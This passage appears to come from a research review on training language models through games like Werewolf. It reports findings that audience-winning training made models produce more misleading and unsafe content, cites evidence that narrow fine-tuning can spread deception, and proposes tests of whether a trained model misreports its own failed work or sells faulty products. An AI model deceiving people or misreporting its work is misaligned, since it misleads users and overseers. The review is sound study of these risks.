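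El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and found an increase in nine of ten comparisons overall. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate while winning more readers. Most changes in the table are small. If each figure covers one message for each of the 1,024 test items, only Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 misleading posts to 49, is clearly too large to be chance.

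The experiment shows that training to win an audience can make a model less truthful even when its instructions demand the truth. This is relevant to rewarding influence in Werewolf, where werewolves have no such instruction. However, El and Zou measured falsehoods in the same tasks they used for training, so their results do not show that the habit spreads to other settings. They cite earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe data also became harmful or deceptive in other areas. It is uncertain whether training on Werewolf has that effect, since lying is part of the game.

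*MARSHAL* did test whether the effects of game training transfer, but it measured reasoning ability. Yuan and colleagues placed their game-trained model in two existing systems where several copies of a model work on a problem together, by debating in one and cooperating in the other. Across seven sets of mathematics and science questions, average accuracy rose from 72.5 to 76.0 percent with debate and from 79.1 to 82.2 percent with cooperation. The largest single gain was 10 points on a mathematics competition, which is three more correct answers if the set contains that competition's usual 30 problems.

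The model's written reasoning suggests that it carried a competitive stance from the games into a discussion about mathematics. In tic-tac-toe, it learned to recognize when it was the second player and to defend. When it had the opposing side in a debate, it noted that it should look for a different answer and convince the judge. Yuan and colleagues point out that it took a negative stance instead of just solving the problem. This was not dishonest, because debaters are supposed to argue their assigned side, and an untrained model given the same side might have done the same. The training games involved no verbal lying, although poker players can bluff with their bets, and the main tests measured correctness rather than honesty.

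A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions before and after Werewolf training, without mentioning a game. Some questions should give it a reason to mislead, for example by asking it to report on its own failed work or sell a product with a known fault. Comparing it with a second model, trained for just as long but only in honest village roles, would show whether any change came from practising deception or from fine-tuning in general. Researchers would also need to vary the reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion alone can increase a model's influence without making its beliefs more accurate, and they propose also checking whether the model understands the situation and whether its influence serves an appropriate goal.
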